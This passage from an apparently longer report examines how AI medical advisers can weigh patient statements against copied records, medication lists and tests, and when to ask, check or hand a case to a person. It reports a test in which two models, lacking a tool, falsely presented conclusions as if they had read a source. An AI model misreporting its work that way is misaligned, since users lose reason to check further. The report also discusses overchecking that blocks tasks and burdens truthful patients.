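Independent source: 8 × 8 = 64. Copied answer: 8 × 1 = 8.

The patient's answer alone puts the probability of illness at 47%. The independent source raises it to 88%, while the copy leaves it unchanged. If half the entries are copies and the adviser can't tell which, a matching entry raises the probability to only 59%.

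Copying is common in health records. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed 104 million notes from one American health system and found that 50.1% of the words repeated earlier text about the same patient. Almost half of the repeated text came from a different author, so notes signed by two people do not show that both asked the question. Much of this text is presumably true, and Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a reasonable response to badly designed software. But they warn that copies can spread an error so widely that nobody can correct it.

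In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked the copied parts of 173 intensive-care notes against medication logs, scan reports and other data. A single reviewer judged that 86% of the notes contained errors, with about three per note on average. Most were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving.

Physical examination findings, which Luo and colleagues recommend as outside data, were also sometimes copied. In a quarter of the notes, part of the examination section came from another author, and in a further tenth, all of it did. Software that treated each note as a fresh examination could count one doctor's finding several times.

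Software can detect copied wording, and *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends that AI systems give heavily copied notes less weight or decline to use them. AI scribes may reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied text in emergency notes written with a scribe's help, though the researchers did not check whether the notes were accurate. But a scribe that records the same false answer at three appointments could word it differently each time, and a search for copied text might not reveal that the three notes share an origin.

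### How often the record is wrong about medicines

Medication lists for the same patient often differ, even though they should be among the easiest records to check. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) compared three lists for each of 751 older Dutch patients who took several medicines: one from the family doctor, one from the pharmacy, and one from a nurse who visited the patient at home. For 71.9% of patients, the three lists differed on at least one medicine.

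Of the medicines, 21.8% had a discrepancy. The rate was 15.5% for medicines with a fixed dose and schedule but 38.2% for those that patients took as needed. In about a third of the discrepancies, only the patient had mentioned the medicine. About 61% of the patients also took something bought without a prescription, which a prescription list would not normally include.

The data are from 2010–2012, and linked computer systems may have improved matters since. But *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department*, a more recent study, found that the electronic prescription record matched what patients used in only 35.5% of cases. So when a patient and the record disagree about medicines, there is often no good reason to favour the record.

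Patients also find mistakes in other parts of their records. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 22,889 people who had read their doctors' notes. Of these, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, and 42.3% of those considered it serious. One had been sober for six years, but the record still described social drinking, and each new doctor believed it. Another had seen a doctor about hand pain and found a note saying there was none. Only about a fifth of those invited responded, and nobody confirmed the mistakes independently. Still, while a record can expose a patient's false answer, these examples show that asking the patient can also correct a false record.

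### When no source can settle the matter

The source an adviser needs may be unavailable. In one test, *AgentAbstain* (2026) removed the tool for reading applications on a university's financial-aid website. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools instead and presented their conclusions as if they had read the application. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, declined to use a substitute. Falsely implying that a source was checked is worse than admitting that it could not be, because it gives the user no reason to look further.

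Pain, mood and intention are harder to verify because no instrument measures them directly. A scan can show a damaged disc but not how much pain it causes. Doctors face this problem with functional neurological disorder, in which the brain malfunctions without structural damage and causes symptoms such as weakness, tremor or seizures. The disorder often follows an injury, so courts sometimes have to decide whether a claimant is exaggerating.

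In *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder*, Yogarajah, Teodoro and Agrawal (2026) write that no test can confidently identify symptoms that someone produces on purpose. They recommend asking the person in detail what they can and cannot do in daily life, assessing what they can actually do, and comparing the two. The assessor interviews the patient, gathers accounts from other people, and arranges years of health records into a timeline. Observations by professionals who have seen the patient in everyday situations are especially useful.

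Only a large discrepancy suggests deliberate deception, such as when someone who claims to be unable to walk appears on video playing football. Small discrepancies are normal in this disorder because attention changes the symptoms. For example, a weak leg may push harder when the patient is concentrating on the other one.

An accurate measurement can show that someone's account is wrong, but not whether they are lying. Yogarajah and colleagues describe a study in which people with tremor kept diaries for five days while wearing devices that recorded their movements. Those with functional tremor overestimated how long they had been shaking by 65%, and those with other kinds of tremor by 28%. Yogarajah and colleagues attribute the errors to attention rather than dishonesty. An AI system that treated every such error as a lie would accuse many honest patients.

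Some apparent contradictions come from different uses of words. A patient who sits fairly comfortably but rates their pain as ten out of ten may mean that it is the worst it has ever been, or that they feel overwhelmed. No outside data would show which they mean, so the way to find out is to ask them.

An AI adviser could use a limited version of this approach by asking what someone with back pain managed to do yesterday, comparing the answer with what they said last month, and inviting a relative to describe what they have seen. For low mood, it might help to ask whether the person still goes to work or sees friends. The relative's account is most useful if it describes something they saw for themselves, since a husband who only repeats what his wife told him adds no independent evidence. Consistency over several months is also weak evidence when every answer comes from the same person.

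### What an imperfect source can still add

An outside source that is often wrong still helps if its errors are independent of the patient's and the adviser knows roughly how often the source is wrong.

In the earlier example with fabricating patients, two yes answers left the probability of illness at 28%, and a positive result from a test that is right 90% of the time raised it to 77%. If the test were right only 70% of the time, a positive result would raise the probability to 47%, and a negative one would lower it to 14%. Either result would still be useful. The harm comes from misjudging the test's accuracy. An adviser that believed the test was right 90% of the time would report 77% after a positive result, when the right figure was 47%.

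Several mediocre sources can be more accurate together than any one of them is alone. If three sources are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Researchers have begun to train medical agents to weigh sources in this way. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) describes a chest X-ray system with six diagnostic tools, instructed to consult several and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The agent in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) learned by trial and error which tool to trust for each type of question, and outperformed earlier methods. This kind of training requires many cases with known answers. Hospitals can assemble those for X-rays, but would find it much harder to assemble cases in which they know whether patients told the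 truth about their medicines.

A model also has to use the information it has about a source's reliability. When Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as having low reliability and told six models to consider the label, the models still adopted them 70.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for a high-reliability label and 75.4% with no label. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered the rate to 70.0% without reducing accuracy when the results were correct. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge lowered it to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy on correct results by about three points. These effects are so small that designers would probably do better to have ordinary software calculate how much weight to give each source.

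Models can make good use of a reliable checker. In a separate run of Bronder's colour-code task, Claude Opus 5 had a tool that always returned the correct code. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the 96 false codes. The instructions differed from those in the other runs, so the tool may not fully explain the result. Checking also had no downside for the model, whereas in a real consultation an examination or blood test takes time and money, and its result may be wrong.

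## When should a system ask, check or hand the case over?

In a real consultation, an adviser doesn't know whether the statements it has received are complete and true, incomplete, or false, so it can't simply pick the matching defence.

Language models are poor at judging when to ask, check or hand a case over, even when nothing they have been told is false. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer hard questions or explain why they couldn't. A model was supposed to ask the user if the question lacked information, and to use a tool or get help if the question was sound but too hard. On factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 for recognising defective questions but only 29 for recognising its own limits. On mathematics, Qwen3-235B scored 85 for recognising its own limits, while the version trained to reason at length scored 0. Ren and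 colleagues suspect that such training leads a model to treat every problem as solvable, so that when it fails, it attributes the failure to the question. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that models tend to call a question ambiguous and seldom say that they lack the ability to answer it.

In consultations, the bigger danger may be that systems show too little doubt of any kind. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Models identified a case as not yet decidable 5.2% of the time when patients gave their full history, and only 13.8% of the time when patients gave 20% of it.

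### Deciding, asking and deferring

Tests of medical models often let the model either answer or abstain. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) splits abstaining into two actions, so a model can diagnose the patient, ask for one more piece of information, or defer to a clinician. Yang and Wu made 200 versions of 50 artificial cases by showing each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence.

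The models had no information about whether evidence was missing or how much, so they had to judge from the clinical content alone. A model that chose to ask received a list of the hidden items, picked one, and got the answer from the case file. It then had to diagnose or defer.

| Model | Diagnosed at once | Asked | Deferred at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
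| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 versions. Some of this disagreement may come from their settings, since GPT ran with its reasoning switched off.

In the 105 versions where Qwen asked for information and something was left to reveal, Yang and Wu compared the item it picked with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after its own choice and 57.1% after the random one, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. It gave a correct diagnosis 43.8% of the time after its own choice and 38.1% after the random one, a smaller difference that could easily be chance. When Qwen did give a diagnosis, it was right about two-thirds of the time either way. The information it chose seems to have made it more likely to give a diagnosis, but no more accurate when it did. A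 designer therefore shouldn't take a model's readiness to answer as a sign that it has asked enough.

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same versions with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain.

| Outcome for Qwen | Two choices | Three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 52.5% | 39.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| No diagnosis | 31.5% | 46.0% |

The extra choice prevented many correct diagnoses and hardly any wrong ones. In the versions with complete evidence, wrong diagnoses did fall from 18% to 4%, but most of this improvement probably came from answering less often. In half of those versions, Qwen asked for more information when none was left, and the researchers counted this as no diagnosis.

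Every answer in the case files was true, and the models could not check the answers against another source. The experiment therefore covers only the choice between asking and handing the case over. The dataset also has no agreed right action for each version, so the results show how differently the models behave but not which behaves best.

### A rule based on the recommendation

A system doesn't need to know whether a statement is false to work out how much depends on it. It can produce its recommendation with the statement and again without it. That suggests a rule:

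- Ask when a missing fact could change the recommendation and the source is able to supply it.
- Check when the recommendation rests on a single uncorroborated statement and independent data could confirm or contradict it.
- Hand the case over when neither is possible and an error would be serious.

In all other cases the system can advise. The rule is an inference from the evidence on each defence, and no study appears to have tested it as a whole.

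A system advising a woman with a headache should ask about her medicines if nobody has mentioned them, because a blood thinner would rule out ibuprofen and she knows what she takes. If she says she takes nothing, the system should check the pharmacy's log, because recommending ibuprofen would otherwise depend on her answer alone. If she reports a stiff neck, the system should hand the case over to a person who can see her, because she might have meningitis, which is dangerous and which no record can rule out.

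Testing statements one at a time can miss what a recommendation depends on. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act on stored notes. To label their test cases, they reversed one assumption at a time and recorded whether the outcome of the action changed. Where reversing either of two assumptions alone made no difference, they reversed both. The woman's fever and stiff neck could also need to be tested together. Either symptom, with the headache, might be enough to send her to hospital, so removing one at a time would make both look unimportant. Since both reports come from her, the software should remove them together. The "single statement" in the rule therefore has to include everything that depends on a single source.

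Whether a system should check a statement depends as much on the action it will take as on the statement itself. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent has a delivery address that it stored sixty days ago. It can reasonably post printed documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

### When is a test worth doing?

Doctors have had a formula for this kind of choice since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A test is useful only if its result could change the treatment, which is a stricter standard than expected information gain. Pauker and Kassirer derived two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one (the testing threshold), treat without testing above the higher one (the test-treatment threshold), and test only between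 them.

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) includes the cost of the test in the thresholds. B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill, H is the harm of treating someone who isn't, and T is the cost and harm of the test, all in the same units. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test classifies correctly, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it classifies correctly.

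Testing threshold = ((1 − specificity) × H + T) / ((1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B)

Test-treatment threshold = (specificity × H − T) / (specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B)

In the earlier worked example, a patient said yes to two symptoms and the available test was right 90% of the time. Suppose the benefit of treating an ill patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one (B = 9, H = 1), and running the test counts as a tenth of that harm (T = 0.1).

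Testing threshold = (0.1 + 0.1) / (0.1 + 8.1) = 2.4%

Test-treatment threshold = (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.9) = 44%

If a fifth of patients fabricate their answers, the probability of illness given the two answers is 28%, and the patient should have the test. An adviser that takes the answers at face value calculates 88% and recommends treatment without testing. It applies the formula correctly but skips the one check that could have exposed a false story. This is a good reason to trigger checks by fixed rules rather than rely on the confidence of a model that may already be misled.

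Higher stakes do not always call for more testing. If the benefit of treatment were 99 times the harm, the test-treatment threshold would drop to 7%, and a patient with a 28% chance of illness should be treated without testing. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) report tuberculosis thresholds based on doctors' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV. For a stable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, a test was worthwhile if the chance of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08% to 23%, because a false negative would be more dangerous.

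Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for agents whose checks are sometimes wrong. Above a certain level of stakes, even a reassuring check would not justify going ahead, so the agent should decline without checking. For a medical adviser, that means handing the case over at once.

The formula's result depends on the values put into it, and doctors' values are hard to determine. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, calculations put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at around 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. This may be because doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. Whoever designs an adviser has to make a partly moral choice about which figure to use.

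### Checking some statements instead of all

Suppose patients make 1,000 statements, of which 50 are false. A check catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Decisions depend on only 200 of the statements, including 40 of the false ones.

| | Check all 1,000 | Check only the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| False statements caught | 40 | 32 |
| False statements missed | 10 | 18 |
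| False alarms | 95 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 67% |

The figure of 30% is realistic, since about a third of the blocks in the radiology study were justified.

Checking the other 800 statements would catch eight more false ones and add 79 false alarms, about ten for each false statement caught. The extra checks are worth doing only if missing one false statement does more harm than ten false alarms. By assumption, none of the eight affects a decision, so missing them does almost no harm today.

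Statements left unchecked because they seemed irrelevant to the decision could do harm later. The system may have misjudged which statements affect the decision, or a statement that was irrelevant to a headache may matter when the patient needs surgery next year. By then it could be in her record and look like an established fact. One easy precaution is to store the statement as unchecked and have the software check it if a later decision depends on it.

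The example also assumes that false statements are concentrated where they matter. If they were spread evenly, the 200 would contain only ten, and checking them would catch eight but also raise 19 false alarms. Selective checking would still cover the decisions, but most of its flags would be wrong.

Wang and colleagues compared similar policies in 200 simulated episodes, in which agents used everyday apps and had some outdated notes. Under their selective policy, an agent weighed the burden of each check against the chance that it would change what the agent did.

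| Policy | Harmful actions | Tasks completed | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 19.5% | 35.5% | 0 |
| Check everything | 8.5% | 11.0% | 5.6 |
| Check selectively | 10.0% | 28.0% | 2.1 |

Agents that checked everything avoided harm in only three more episodes than agents that checked selectively, but they completed 34 fewer tasks. None of the agents gave medical advice, and an error in an app usually does less harm than a missed diagnosis, so a hospital might accept more uncompleted tasks.

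The timing of a check can matter more than the number of checks. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that coding agents solved 76.6% of problems when 4% of their steps were checked, all in the closing phase of each task, and 75.0% when every fifth step was checked, which covered 21% of the steps. For an adviser, the equivalent would be to check just before the recommendation goes out. Unnecessary checks can also introduce errors. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), a model that rechecked every answer to a set of mathematics problems changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

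### When to involve a person

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple threshold for handing over. A system should pass a case to a person when its probability of being right is below:

1 − (cost of the person's time / cost of an error)

The threshold is 75% if an error is four times as bad as taking up the person's time, and 98% if it is fifty times as bad. The formula counts handing over as a fixed loss, which ignores the chance that the person also gets it wrong.

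Without guidance, models hand cases over at very different thresholds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its cases when the accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as handing over raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but the share reached 78.8% when the model could also reason at length. Training it on worked calculations made its choices almost perfect, as long as someone supplied the accuracy figure. Ordinary software could do the same arithmetic, so measuring the accuracy is the harder task.

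In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied a choice closer to the one a medical adviser faces. A simulated robot that had failed at a task could act on its own diagnosis, consult another of its sensors, or ask a person. They assumed that the person would be right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. Each repair carried a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong repair added 10, and a question added 3. For a robot whose diagnosis was right 40% of the time, the expected penalty was 7.0 if it acted and 5.4 if it asked, so asking was better. At 80% accuracy, the penalties were 3.0 and 4.8, so acting was better. The two options had equal expected penalties when the robot was right about 59% of the time.

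The six models Pathak and Krishna tested did not behave this way. The models did not adjust how often they asked when the cost of a question changed fourfold, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy instead. Their robot results also show why a system should look for other data before it interrupts anyone. When the robot had dropped an object, force-sensor data identified the cause 99% of the time, compared with 55% for the best method using camera images.

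Accuracy measured only on cooperative patients would overstate how well a medical adviser performs when some patients fabricate. In the founding experiment, GPT-5.4 was right 82.4% of the time with cooperative patients and 63.5% with fabricating ones. If it hands over cases when its expected accuracy is below 75%, it should advise the first group and hand over the second, but it can't tell them apart. If a fifth of patients fabricated, its overall accuracy would be 78.6%, which is above the threshold, so it would keep every case, including those of the fabricating patients. A check can identify some of those cases, which a single threshold cannot do.

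A person's attention is also limited. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human, who can answer only one question at a time. Each question delays the others, so the best moment to ask depends on what every agent needs, and no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal. The paper's method, which accounts for this, cut total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the human's answers are always correct. A nurse who receives cases from hundreds of chatbot conversations would face a similar queue, and a needless handover could delay care for someone with an emergency.

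### Who pays for a false alarm

Checks mostly help people who would otherwise have received wrong advice. But false alarms fall on people who told the truth, some of whom wait longer for advice or have a blood test or scan they didn't need. They can also affect other people indirectly. Sivanathan and colleagues, who want medical AI to be more cautious, warn that sending everyone for further care would crowd emergency departments and teach staff to ignore alarms.

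Being disbelieved can also harm people. *What do we know about medical invalidation and related concepts?*, a review of research on patients whose complaints health professionals dismissed, links the experience to lost trust, delayed treatment, misdiagnosis and unnecessary procedures. Some patients began trying to prove they were ill, which may encourage the kind of exaggeration that made doctors doubt them. *The help-seeking experiences of adolescents and youth with endometriosis* describes young people who came to doubt their own perceptions after adults told them their pain was normal, and who sometimes put off seeking help again. A query from software may hurt less than disbelief from a human professional, but an AI adviser could raise such queries in millions of conversations, and people with the least complete records would be queried most.

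A British case shows how serious these harms can be, though it involved data-matching rather than a language model. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, compared Child Benefit claims with travel records to find families who had left the country. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, it at first suspended payments without notifying people. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reports that HMRC froze payments to more than 23,000 people and later reinstated them for almost three-quarters. A pilot had also checked payroll data, which could show that a parent was still working in Britain, but HMRC removed that step from the early stages when it expanded the scheme.

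The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC estimated a return of 14 to 1 from the scheme, with gross savings of £60 million from 23,794 enquiries. It also records more than 22,500 calls from claimants. A ratio of savings to spending normally leaves out the time claimants spent on those calls and the effect on families of going without the money.

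The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that HMRC now gives flagged families a month to confirm that they still live in the country before it suspends anything. HMRC also promised to shorten the 70-question form that they had to fill in. A medical adviser can't wait a month, but it can ask about a mismatch before refusing. If the woman with the headache has stopped taking warfarin, answering one question takes her a few seconds and gives her a chance to have the record corrected.
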